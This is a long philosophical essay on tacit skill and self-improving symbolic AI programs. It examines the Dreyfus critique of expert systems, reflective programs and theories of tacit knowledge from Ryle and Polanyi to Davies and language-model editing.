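# Tacit skill and self-improvement: can a system get better at what it cannot represent explicitly?

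## The argument that self-improvement stops at what a program can state

Tacit skill is the ability to do something well without being able to explain how. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most riders can stay upright but few can say how they do it. Philosophers distinguish know-how, the ability to do something well whether or not one can explain it, from propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is so and can be put in a sentence. The distinction matters to artificial intelligence because most of the field's programs from the 1950s to the early 1980s ran on propositional knowledge, in the form of facts and rules that somebody had written down.

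Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, who taught operations research there, argued that experts do not follow rules and so cannot explain their skill by stating rules. Over roughly the same period, computer scientists built reflective programs, which hold a description of their own workings and change themselves by editing it. Together, these two bodies of work suggest a limit on self-improvement, because such a program can improve only what its description covers and, if the Dreyfuses are right, the description will always leave out what makes someone an expert.

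### Programs made of rules

A symbolic program works on symbols, which are tokens that stand for things without resembling them, as words do. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, an essay on the philosopher's critique of AI, Brey (2001) stresses that such a program responds only to a symbol's form. It handles the token "dog" according to the token's shape and has no grasp of what a dog is. The program applies formal rules that take in some symbols and put out others, which set off further rules.

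A production rule has the form IF condition THEN action. The program keeps a list of its current facts, and an interpreter, which runs the rules, finds a rule whose condition matches the list and carries out its action. The action often adds a fact to the list, which lets another rule match.

An expert system is a program of this kind for one specialised job. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the builder needs both the facts of the field, which are in the textbooks, and the rules of thumb of good practice, which are mostly in the heads of specialists. Getting specialists to state those rules is called knowledge elicitation. DENDRAL, an early expert system, worked out a molecule's structure from mass spectrograph readings. MYCIN, which McCarthy (1989) counted among the best known, advised physicians.

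Every rule in such a system is an explicit representation in at least one sense of the term, because it is a symbol structure that stands for something and that the system's own processes can read. The stated part of the system's competence is whatever its rules, facts and procedures capture in a form the system can inspect.

### Programs that describe themselves

An ordinary expert system has rules about its subject, such as patients or molecules, while a reflective system also has rules about its own rules. Maes's survey of reflective systems, *Computational reflection*, defines one as a program that reasons about itself in a causally connected way. She illustrates causal connection with a robot arm. The controlling program stores the arm's position; if somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. In a reflective system,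 the same two-way link joins the program to a description of itself, called its self-representation. The part of the program that works on the task is called the object level, and the part that reasons about that work, the metalevel.

MYCIN already had a little of this. One of its rules was roughly "if it is not known whether the patient has factors that interfere with bleeding, conclude that there are none." The condition concerns the state of the program's own knowledge, while the ordinary rules concern blood and bacteria. The rule would do harm if it ran too early, and Maes points out that an obscure piece of code in the interpreter held such rules back until the ordinary ones had run.

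A fuller case is easier to follow with an invented program, one that drives a car off a motorway. Its object level has two braking rules:

- Rule 1: IF the car is on an off-ramp AND its speed is above 40 mph, THEN brake lightly.
- Rule 2: IF the car is on an off-ramp AND the road is wet AND its speed is above 30 mph, THEN brake firmly.

For each rule the program also keeps a record of the ramps where the rule applied and of any skid that followed. Its metalevel has three rules of its own:

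- Metarule A: IF two braking rules match at once, THEN apply the one with more conditions.
- Metarule B: IF a braking rule's record shows two skids, THEN lower the speed in that rule by 5 mph and start a new record.
- Metarule C: IF some term in the program's vocabulary separates a rule's skids from its safe runs, THEN split the rule in two, using that term as an extra condition.

On a wet ramp at 45 mph, both braking rules match, and Metarule A selects firm braking. Metarules B and C improve the system by rewriting the same list of rules that the interpreter consults while driving. The causal connection runs in both directions, because editing the list changes how the car brakes, and each skid is automatically added to the record.

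Suppose now that the car keeps skidding on dry ramps whose curve tightens halfway round. The program's vocabulary covers speed, wet and dry, day and night, and has no term for the shape of a curve. Metarule C tries the terms it has and finds none that separates the bad ramps from the good. Metarule B lowers the speed in Rule 1 to 35 and, after two more skids, to 30. The skidding stops. The car also now crawls round every gentle dry ramp at 30 where 40 was safe. (The dependence of a reflective program on the terms of its self-representation has a name in the literature, theory relativity.)

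Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a human driver in a similar position. After nearly causing an accident by overtaking dangerously, the driver works out which rule was at fault, tightens it, and then passes only when it is exceedingly safe. They say this driver is "doomed to timidity and fear" and, by their definition, cannot progress beyond competence. An expert on an off-ramp, by contrast, feels that the car must slow down and has already moved their foot.

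### The five steps

The argument that joins these two lines of thought runs as follows.

1. Expert performance does not come from applying rules, and experts cannot state what produces it.
2. A reflective system can deliberately change only what its self-representation describes.
3. In a symbolic system, the self-representation contains only what someone, or the program itself, has stated.
4. So the unstated part of competence lies outside the reach of the program's self-improvement.
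5. That unstated part is what separates the expert from the merely competent. So self-improvement stops at competence.

This argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from either side. Steps 1 and 5 draw on the Dreyfuses, who held that expert systems are "at best competent". "Competent" is their technical term for the third of five stages from novice to expert. Their competent chess player is a class A player, who is strong by club standards but ranks below masters and grandmasters. They argued that when a knowledge engineer asks for rules, the expert goes back to the ones learned in school and no longer used, so the program receives a beginner's rules and runs them very fast.

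Step 2 comes from the literature on reflection. According to Maes, a system's self-representation determines both what it can reason about itself and what it can change in itself. She adds in a footnote that no representation is ever complete, and that some kernel of the system must stay out of its own reach if the system is to keep running. She wanted programs that could cope with missing knowledge, conflicting rules and lack of time. Her examples include debugging and stack overflows, and expert intuition is not her subject. Step 3 applies to self-representations made of symbols. A symbol structure exists because either a programmer or some process in the program wrote it. Step 3 needs the words "or the program itself" because the driving program's Rule 1 ends up with a number that no programmer chose.

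Step 4 can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a program may have unstated competence that it cannot modify. For example, whoever chose the driving program's vocabulary judged that speed and wetness are what to watch on a ramp, but no metarule refers to that judgement. On the second reading, a program may lack a human expert's unstated competence, such as the feel for a tightening curve, and be unable to acquire it. Either reading is enough to reach step 5.

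### What Dreyfus was attacking

Dreyfus mainly criticised AI built from facts and rules, especially expert systems, and self-improving programs were at most a side issue. His claim about impossibility was also weaker than step 5, and the unqualified word "stops" comes from the reconstruction. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) calls rule-based AI a research programme at a dead end, with no reason to think it could ever succeed, but concedes that nobody has proved it impossible.

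Two passages in that book's 1992 introduction touch on programs that work on their own rules. In the first, Dreyfus writes that a rule-based system cannot independently recognise situations its rules do not fit and construct new rules, and that the designer supplied whatever intelligence it shows. The second answers Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who had proposed adding "meta-knowledge", knowledge about how to use knowledge, to keep a growing program from slowing down. Dreyfus replies that rules and meta-rules are "just more meaningless facts" and may make matters worse. This dispute is about finding the relevant fact in an enormous store rather than about self-improvement, but the reply would also apply to Metarules A to C.

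Lenat, whom Dreyfus picked as an opponent, had already tried to build the ability that Dreyfus found missing. His program AM explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, traces AM's limits to its apparent inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its successor, Eurisko, was meant to fix this, and the subtitle of Lenat's paper *EURISKO* describes a program that learns new heuristics and domain concepts. Greiner's *Overview of EURISKO* (1981) also lists new representations and new control procedures among the things the program could generate and incorporate. Eurisko is therefore the best candidate among the symbolic programs of the period for a test of the five-step argument.

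In the 1992 introduction, Dreyfus discusses Lenat for about fifteen pages without mentioning AM or Eurisko. The discussion is about Cyc, Lenat's later project to write down common sense as a vast stock of facts and rules. The book's index has no entry for Eurisko or Lenat, but this is weak evidence because the index does not cover the introduction. Dreyfus may have discussed Eurisko elsewhere, but he left it out of his longest reply to Lenat, who built it.

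One possible reason is how the Dreyfus brothers divided the field. Their essay in *Daedalus* describes two rival schools, one that manipulated symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and one that modelled the brain and took learning as its model. A symbolic program that learns does not fit neatly into either school.

Researchers from the two literatures had at least met. The conference record by Winograd, Davis and colleagues (1985), in *Expert Systems*, lists Stuart Dreyfus, Brian Cantwell Smith and Randall Davis as members of a panel on how far expert systems could go. Maes took the idea of theory relativity from Smith's work on reflection, and Davis's program TEIRESIAS is one of her examples of a reflective rule-based system. Their appearance together is not evidence that anyone on the panel combined the two claims in the form given here.

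### The assumption between steps 3 and 4

Step 4 does not follow from the steps before it. Step 2 is about what a reflective system can change *deliberately*, by reasoning about itself, while step 4 is about self-improvement of any kind. The argument needs the further premise that every improvement a program makes to itself passes through its self-representation.

Suppose the driving program's builder adds a small routine that stores several hundred snapshots of the road ahead, each with a number for how hard to brake. After a skid, the routine raises the numbers for the snapshots most similar to the latest camera images. After needlessly harsh braking, it lowers them. No metarule refers to the snapshots, and the list of rules does not describe them. If tightening ramps look different from gentle ones on camera, the car might learn to slow down only on the tightening ones, even though the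 program would still have no term for the shape of a curve. Steps 1 to 3 would still hold, but the added premise would be false, and step 4 would apply only to deliberate self-improvement.

The Dreyfuses reject the corresponding premise for people. In their account, a learner gets past competence when good outcomes strengthen some responses and bad outcomes weaken others, without the learner stepping back to revise a theory. They say proficiency seems to develop only in this way. Hubert Dreyfus did not insist on the premise for machines either. He called reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to a signal of good or bad results, "a small step in the right direction", but doubted that much progress would follow in the foreseeable future.

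## What it means for a skill to be unstated

The five-step argument starts from experts who cannot explain what they do and ends with programs whose self-representation leaves something out. These are different conditions. To say that a system "cannot represent explicitly" some part of its skill may mean any of four things:

- The possessor cannot say it. A cyclist stays upright but cannot tell a learner how.
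- No symbol in the system stands for it. A pocket calculator adds correctly although nothing in its memory stands for the rules of addition.
- The self-representation has no term for it. The driving program had no word for the shape of a curve, so no metarule could mention one.
- No description above the level of physical mechanism captures it. Nobody, inside the system or outside it, could do better than list the states of its neurons or circuits.

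The argument moves from what experts cannot say (step 1) to what a self-representation has no term for (step 4). That move is valid only if the two conditions occur together, and often they don't.

Cycling is a good example. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, worked out the rule cyclists follow to stay upright. For a given lean, the rider must steer a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed. The radius is v²/(g tan θ), where v is the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rider leaning five degrees at 5 metres per second needs a radius of about 29 metres, or about 7 metres at half that speed. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, even though it fits on one line.

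A system can also hold a symbol that its self-representation cannot access. Suppose the driving program's steering routine measures the bend of the road and stores it as a number. The system now has a symbol for the shape of the curve, but if the braking metarules cannot read that number, they still cannot take the shape into account.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins 1986), a paper on what programs contain without representing it, gives an example of the reverse case, where no symbol exists but a statement would be easy. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" will take a driver to Cummins's house. The directions don't state where he lives, and nobody could work out the location without following them on the ground or on a map, although Cummins could easily give the address.

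Skill that no higher-level description captures is much harder to illustrate. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) distinguishes it from a milder condition, in which a network follows a rule that an observer can find, but only with special tools and a lot of interpretive work. In the severe condition, some inner structure guides behaviour, but nobody could assign it a meaning even in principle. She adds that this depends partly on the observer's concepts, since a technical vocabulary may describe a structure that everyday words cannot. Failing to find a description is therefore weak evidence that none exists. No system could represent a skill of the severe kind to itself, whereas a better vocabulary or better access could make the other kinds representable.

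### Ryle's regress and the intellectualist reply

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued in the 1940s that acting intelligently cannot always mean consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules well or badly, because they may pick the wrong rule or apply the right one at the wrong moment. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule, then consulting that rule intelligently would require a second rule about choosing and applying rules, the second would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act. Since people do act intelligently, somebody must at some point apply a rule well without consulting another.

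*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), which applies Ryle's ideas to neural networks, quotes his example of a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but "cannot tell us or himself any recipes for them." Ryle thought that practice usually comes before maxims. People fished and cooked before Izaak Walton and Mrs Beeton wrote manuals for beginners. A boy learning chess, however, usually memorises the rules before he can play. Ryle remarked that the boy may later lose the ability to recite the rules but still follow them perfectly well.

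In a rule-based program, the regress stops at the interpreter, which applies rules without looking up how to do so. Ryle's argument therefore shows that every rule-following system has some competence it does not get from consulting rules, but that competence could be very small. The ability to check whether 45 is greater than 40 would satisfy the argument, and that ability is not what separates a chess master from a class A player. Step 5 requires the unstated competence to be what makes someone an expert, and the Dreyfuses have to support that claim with evidence about experts.

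Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's 2001 paper *Knowing How* replied to Ryle and defended intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. Someone who knows where to park knows, of some place, that it is a place to park. Similarly, they argued, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. Ryle's regress assumes that using knowledge always takes a separate, intelligent act of considering it. But a person opening a door uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open it without stopping to consider that fact. The regress does not start if considering a proposition need not be a further intelligent act.

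A spectator can point at a cyclist and know "that is a way to ride" without being able to ride. Stanley and Williamson answer this difficulty by saying that the rider must grasp the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means grasping it as something to do. The philosopher John Koethe objected that this reintroduces know-how under another name.

The objection seems strong, but the builder of an expert system hardly needs to settle it. On the intellectualist view, the cyclist knows that "this is a way for me to ride", where "this" refers to what the cyclist's body is doing at that moment. A knowledge engineer could not use that sentence. Know-how might therefore be entirely propositional and still be hard to elicit.

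### Polanyi and Collins on why people cannot tell

Polanyi's best-known remark is that "we can know more than we can tell". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, retell the example he opened with. People can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. But a police witness with an Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, can put together a likeness that other people recognise. The kit works because the witness can match each drawing against the remembered face. So whether people can tell what they know may depend on the means of telling, such as words or pictures.

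Polanyi attributed people's inability to state a skill to where their attention goes when they use it. Someone hammering a nail focuses on the nail, while the feel of the hammer in their palm guides the stroke. Pianists falter when they start paying attention to their fingers.

Some knowledge may therefore be lost when it is spelled out. Chuma and colleagues distinguish between tacitness that a new question can remove and tacitness that explication destroys. Their example of the second kind is a computer memory they designed. When addresses in the memory are allowed to collide, a confidence score emerges that ranks direct routes through its records above roundabout ones. Repairing every collision makes each route exactly recoverable but removes the ranking. The example proves that the second kind is possible in a machine, but it cannot settle whether the pianist's trouble has the same structure.

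In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unstated because of how people happen to deal with one another. They keep secrets, don't realise what the other person lacks, or don't know that some detail matters. Collins had seen this in the 1970s among physicists trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he studied succeeded from written accounts alone. Certain electrical leads had to be short, which anyone who noticed could have written down, but some people with working lasers had met this requirement without knowing that it mattered.

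Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Polanyi's formula is correct, but a rider cannot calculate fast enough to use it. Collins suggested that a rider might be able to follow the formula in very weak gravity, where a bicycle would topple slowly. A machine with quick sensors can follow it in normal gravity.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living in it. To ride in traffic, a cyclist needs balance but also has to know what a driver's glance at a junction means in that city, and such conventions shift without anyone deciding to change them. Collins saw no way to give this knowledge to a machine that did not take part in social life. Language models have since made the claim harder to defend in its general form, because they learn many conventions from text without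 programmers specifying them.

All three kinds can be described as things experts know but cannot say, but they have very different consequences for a program. Better interviews might extract the relational kind. The somatic kind may be easy to build even when no practitioner can describe it. Only the collective kind gives a reason to expect lasting trouble, because it requires access to a community's practice, which a wider vocabulary for self-description would not provide.

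### The chess program that brought its queen out early

Like people, symbolic programs have some unstated skill. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A designer of chess programs criticised a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett observed that the program explicitly represented nothing roughly synonymous with "I should get my queen out early."

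Cummins takes this passage and asks where the habit could be. One answer is that the program builds the goal while it runs. It might have a rule to deploy its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, the program will construct the goal of deploying the queen and store it in memory, although no programmer wrote it. Cummins finds this case boring because the goal is represented after all. The case is favorable for a reflective program, since a metarule that can read the list of current goals could find this one and delete it.

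The habit could instead come from the order in which the program checks its pieces. Cummins imagines a program that starts with its lowest-rated pieces and moves the queen only when no other move scores well enough. This should keep the queen back early in the game. But if the programmer designed the scoring mainly for the middle and end of the game, it might give a lot of credit for aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the pawn and knight moves score too low and the program turns to the queen within a few moves. Each part looks reasonable by itself, and no symbol represents the resulting habit.

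A third possibility is that the habit arises from how the program's tactics interact with its opponents' replies. The program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good players exploit until it can protect its knights only by bringing its queen out early. Cummins comments that in this case early deployment is really the opponent's goal. Someone who inspected the program without watching it play strong opponents might never discover the flaw.

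Finally, the program might contain an instruction to bring out the queen early and execute it. Dennett had ruled out an explicit statement of this sort, but Cummins includes the case because executing a rule differs from representing one. The interpreter reads the instruction, but the chess program it runs has no access to that instruction and cannot use it as a premise or check it against the results of its games. Cummins adds in a footnote that the difference matters only if the system is to alter its own productions, in which case it must represent them as rules. The difference therefore matters for self-improvement, in which a system alters its own productions.

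These examples suggest that a symbolic program isn't fully stated just because somebody typed it in. You could inspect every line of the program that considers its pieces in order and not find the most useful fact about how it plays. The wandering queen is a weakness, but a strength could arise in the same way. With a different scoring rule, the same ordering might produce a program that reliably castles early, and this might surprise the programmer just as much.

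### When information counts as explicit

Dennett later distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation, as Spitzer (2016) describes in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. A system represents something explicitly when it physically stores an item with that meaning and can interpret and use it. It represents something implicitly when its explicit representations logically imply it. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett explained tacit representation using a pocket calculator. Its circuits produce 4 from 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because engineers built them to behave as arithmetic requires.

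Spitzer compares this with a calculator that looks up its answers in a stored table. The two could give identical answers to every question. If the table's entry for 7 × 8 were wrong, a repair routine could find and replace that one entry. The circuit has no entry for 7 × 8, and a fault in it might spoil thousands of answers at once.

Spitzer argues that circuitry counts as representation because it carries information about how to add and has the function of doing so. She thinks Dreyfus's objections apply to explicit representation but largely not to tacit representation. Cummins argues that information a system merely embodies does not work like knowledge or belief, "even tacit knowledge or belief", because the system cannot reason from it or test it against evidence. They disagree partly about the word "representation", but Cummins's focus on whether a system can reason from its information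 is more useful for deliberate self-improvement, because a metalevel cannot reason about what it cannot read.

The line between explicit and implicit is also blurred. In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that whether information counts as explicit depends on how much computation a system needs to extract it. If a chess position is stored as a list of pieces and squares, the white king's location can be read directly from the list. Working out whether the king is in check takes a few comparisons. Finding out whether White can force mate in twelve moves may take an enormous search, although the position and the rules of chess determine the answer. Dennett's definition counts both the check and the forced mate as implicitly represented, but a program with a few seconds to move can use the information about check and probably not the information about mate.

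Kirsh's strict version requires that information be extractable in a fixed amount of time. Hardly any English sentence would then count as explicit, because longer sentences generally take longer to process. The idea holds up better if explicitness is a matter of degree. It also shows that a system can have something stated without having it available. A reflective program could in principle work out from its own code that it tends to bring the queen out early, or it could play a thousand games against itself and count, but it would still need a reason to count queen moves.

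### Davies's definition and the case of language models

When an outsider describes a program's habit, the pattern described may have no single cause inside the program. In Budding's example, a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and its answers may fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised the same difficulty about grammar, asking what makes one set of rules a speaker's own if several sets match what the speaker says and the speaker states none of them.

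In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies gave a causal account of tacit knowledge, in which knowing a rule tacitly takes more than behaving as if one had stored it but doesn't require storing it. Budding explains Davies's three conditions using a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin.

1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must mean something. Sentences and city names do.
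2. Causal systematicity: where inputs share a pattern of meaning, one inner mechanism must handle them all. Every question about the Eiffel Tower should reach "Paris" by way of a common cause.
3. Syntactic structure: those inputs must share some physical property that switches the common mechanism on.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail the condition of causal systematicity even if it never made a mistake. Tampering with one of its memorised sentences would change a single answer, whereas tampering with a shared mechanism would change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower.

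Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Because the inputs about coffee have no property in common, he argued, nothing can reliably activate a common mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity can steer related inputs into the same processing.

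Closeness among inputs shows at most that they could share a mechanism. Budding's evidence that they do comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it gave wrong answers, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then changed the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and mostly did not affect unrelated facts, as one would expect if the paraphrases shared a mechanism.

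Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits didn't always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes changed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so the tracing method may not have located the mechanism. The evidence still makes it hard to flatly deny that the model has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, at least of simple facts. We can learn little from it about skills such as judging a chess position. The model can also put the fact into words, since it prints "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. So knowledge can be tacit in Davies's sense even when the knower can state it, which is usually not true of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

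Davies's condition is attractive for self-improvement because a program can alter a whole family of behaviours by editing their common cause. If a habit arises from hundreds of unrelated causes, a name for it still helps the program detect it, but does not identify anything the program could adjust.

### A missing skill and an unnamed one

Step 4 could be read in two ways, and each requires a different repair. The unstated part of a skill may be missing from the program, or it may be present but inaccessible to the program's metalevel.

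A chess program built from rules that a master dictated can lack a skill because the master could not state it. The master may sense when an attack is about to lose momentum but be unable to put that sense into words. Giving the program more terms for its own workings would not help, because the program does not contain the skill they would describe. It would have to acquire the skill, for example through a better way of drawing out the master's knowledge or through practice.

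The wandering queen is the opposite case. The system already has the habit, and its causes are in the order of consideration and the credit for aggression. Interviewing a master would not reveal it, because the master does not have it. The metalevel might find the habit if it had a term such as "queen moves before move ten" and kept a record of how those games ended. It would then need access to the scoring rule to change it. Or a routine outside the metalevel could adjust the scoring after each loss until the queen stopped coming out early.

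Adding a missing skill can give a system a skill it cannot inspect. Suppose the driving program's snapshot routine supplied the missing feel for tightening curves and later went wrong on icy ramps. The metalevel could lower the speeds in its braking rules, but it could not find the fault in the snapshots' numbers.

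## Dreyfus's case that experts do not follow rules

The Dreyfuses support step 1 mainly by describing how adults learn a skill from an instructor, using driving as an example of a bodily skill and chess as an example of an intellectual one. On their account, a learner moves from rules to particular cases, and an expert no longer uses the rules, even automatically. They opposed a view that they traced from Plato to Piaget and Chomsky, on which a learner begins with particular cases and gradually abstracts more sophisticated rules from them.

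### Five stages from rules to cases

Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) begins with a novice. The instructor supplies rules that mention only features a beginner can recognise without any experience of the task. A student driver shifts into second gear when the speedometer needle points to ten. A new chess player learns a value for each type of piece and always makes an exchange that captures more value than it loses. A computer could follow these rules, but they work badly. The car stalls if the driver shifts too soon on a hill, and the chess player is fooled by any opponent who sacrifices a valuable piece for a tactical advantage.

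Advanced beginners follow rules about things that people learn to recognise only through experience. A driver shifts up when the motor sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. A chess player attacks a weakened king's side, although nobody has a precise definition of one. Dreyfus calls such rules maxims and, following Polanyi, says they are useful only to someone who already understands the domain a little. Even at this stage, the stated rules leave out part of the skill, because the sound of a straining motor can't be put into a sentence and students learn it from examples.

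Competent performers recognise so many features that they no longer know which ones matter, so they cope by choosing a plan. A class A chess player who decides to attack the enemy king concentrates on the pieces defending it and ignores weaknesses in their own position. A competent driver on an off-ramp considers speed and road surface, decides the car is going too fast, and then chooses whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. Rules still guide the reasoning within a plan. Competent performers would also like rules for choosing the plan, but there are more kinds of situation than anyone can name, so they have to choose without a rule and accept the result. In the terms used for reflective programs, they have object-level rules but cannot find enough metarules.

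At the proficient stage, the plan comes to mind without the performer choosing it. A driver approaching a wet curve feels that the car is going too fast but must still work out what to do about it. A chess master sees at once that the position calls for an attack, then calculates how to carry it out. According to Dreyfus, learners can see what is going on before they can react without deliberating because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it, so seeing takes less experience to master.

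The expert no longer needs rules to choose an action either. An expert driver sorts situations that look alike to a proficient driver into smaller classes, each with its own response, and brakes without deliberating. Chess grandmasters sense the best move and can play at five to ten seconds a move without playing much worse. The Dreyfuses cite estimates that such a player can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position (in one paper) or 100,000 (in another).

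The best direct support for the stages comes from the nursing researcher Patricia Benner, who interviewed and observed nurses at different levels of skill. Evidence from other fields is less favourable. In *Expertise and Intuition*, a psychological critique of the Dreyfuses' theory, Gobet and Chassy point out that physics novices attend to the concrete surface of a problem, while experts solve it at a deeper and more abstract level. They also doubt that people pass through stages, since the same person may work fluently in one part of a field and laboriously in another. These objections undermine the idea that expertise always moves from the abstract to the concrete. They weaken step 1 less, because a physicist who grasps a problem abstractly may still be unable to say how they recognised what kind of problem it was.

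### Feigenbaum's compiled rules

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who developed DENDRAL, agreed that experts often can't say what they know, but he thought they still had rules, which practice had "compiled." A compiler translates a program from text that people can read into instructions that a machine runs directly. Adults don't have to think about every step of tying their shoes, as children do when learning, but Feigenbaum held that they still had the knowledge. The knowledge engineer's job was to extract such knowledge from experts.

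Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare him to Socrates. In an early Plato dialogue, Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet, what standard he uses to recognise pious acts. Euthyphro answers with examples of gods and men behaving piously. Socrates demands the rule behind the examples and never gets it. Plato later suggested that experts had learned the principles of subjects such as morality and mathematics in another life and forgotten them. The Dreyfuses regard the idea of compiled rules as a modern version of this.

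Feigenbaum, like Socrates with Euthyphro, had trouble getting rules from experts. When he suggested a rule, the expert would typically agree, then add that anyone who has seen enough patients, rocks or chip designs learns that it isn't true. "At this point," Feigenbaum commented, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases." The Dreyfuses answered that it does consist of special cases, which is why experts give examples. On their account, an expert pressed for rules can only repeat the ones learned in school.

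This reply makes a prediction that differs from Feigenbaum's. If experts have compiled rules, patient questioning should bring out rules that beginners never learned, and a program running them should do well. PUFF, a program described in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977), fits his side of the dispute. It diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests, using 55 rules that engineers drew from interviews with a lung physiologist. One rule said, roughly, that if a patient has at least mild airway obstruction, at least a mild defect in how gas passes into the blood, and two lung-volume readings above certain thresholds, there is strong evidence of emphysema. No textbook contained these rules. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a match within one degree of severity counted.

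PUFF's rules are hard to dismiss as something the physiologist remembered from school, because the engineers did more than ask for rules. They worked through 100 cases with the physiologist, tested the draft rules on further cases, and revised them when the answers were wrong. The gaps and inconsistencies they found sometimes surprised the physiologist. Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing" but that someone else can uncover this knowledge by painstakingly analyzing many specific problems. In effect, the engineers accepted examples, like those Euthyphro gave Socrates, and worked out the rules themselves.

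PUFF's success doesn't show that the physiologist's brain had been running those 55 rules, because a good summary of the physiologist's judgements would also agree with them. The task was also unusually well suited to rules. An instrument supplied most of the facts as numbers, and somebody had already used some of the skill of examining a patient to grade the cough as mild and the breathlessness as moderately severe before the program started.

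The Dreyfuses mention PUFF in a list of expert systems but don't discuss its results. In *Mindless Machines*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) predict that "no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts." They cite a trial of INTERNIST-I, a program for general medical diagnosis. Of 43 diagnoses that pathologists later confirmed, the program missed 18, a team of clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed 8. The program did clearly worse than the committee, but it missed only three more diagnoses than the hospital's clinicians, who were not beginners. Feigenbaum could also reply that INTERNIST-I still lacked some of the experts' rules, and the trial doesn't show whether the missing knowledge consisted of rules or something else.

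### Julio Kaplan's sums

The Dreyfuses also report an experiment in which Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games against a slightly weaker, master-level player. The Dreyfuses concluded that he could play fluently with his analytical mind fully occupied and no time to construct plans. They found this less surprising after comparing him to a politician in a receiving line, who could probably recognise faces and do sums at the same time.

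Kaplan's games suggest that a strong player can find good moves without consciously reasoning through each one, but a single informal test can't establish much more than that. Gobet and Chassy complain that the Dreyfuses' book leaves out how far apart the two players were in strength, whether Kaplan played differently when he wasn't adding, and how the odd conditions affected his opponent. Without ordinary five-second games for comparison, nobody can tell how much the adding weakened his play, since he may have played much worse than usual and still been the better player.

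Larger experiments suggest that distraction does harm chess play. According to Gobet and Chassy, Robbins and colleagues (1995) found that players chose substantially worse moves when a second task competed for the part of working memory that directs attention. Their test positions were tactical and called for precise calculation, so the Dreyfuses could reply that Kaplan was relying on a feel for strategy. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, because nearly every master game reaches a point where tactics decide it.

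Having less time to think harms chess play less than one might expect. Burns (2004) found that results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, share 81 per cent of their variance with ratings from standard chess, at about three minutes a move. Players who are better at standard chess therefore tend to be better at speed chess too. But the figure is only a comparison between players, so it can't show whether they all get worse when they hurry. Studies that restricted thinking time found that grandmasters do play worse, though still fairly well.

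Even a perfectly controlled version of the test would not settle the dispute with Feigenbaum. Compiled rules, as he described them, don't need conscious attention, so doing sums shouldn't interfere with them. Both sides would therefore expect Kaplan to succeed, although a failure would have been evidence against the Dreyfuses.

### Chunks and the programs that learn them

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, thought that expert intuition was real and that simple mechanisms could explain it. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, a class A player and a beginner for five seconds at a time and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at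 random, the master did no better than the other two, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

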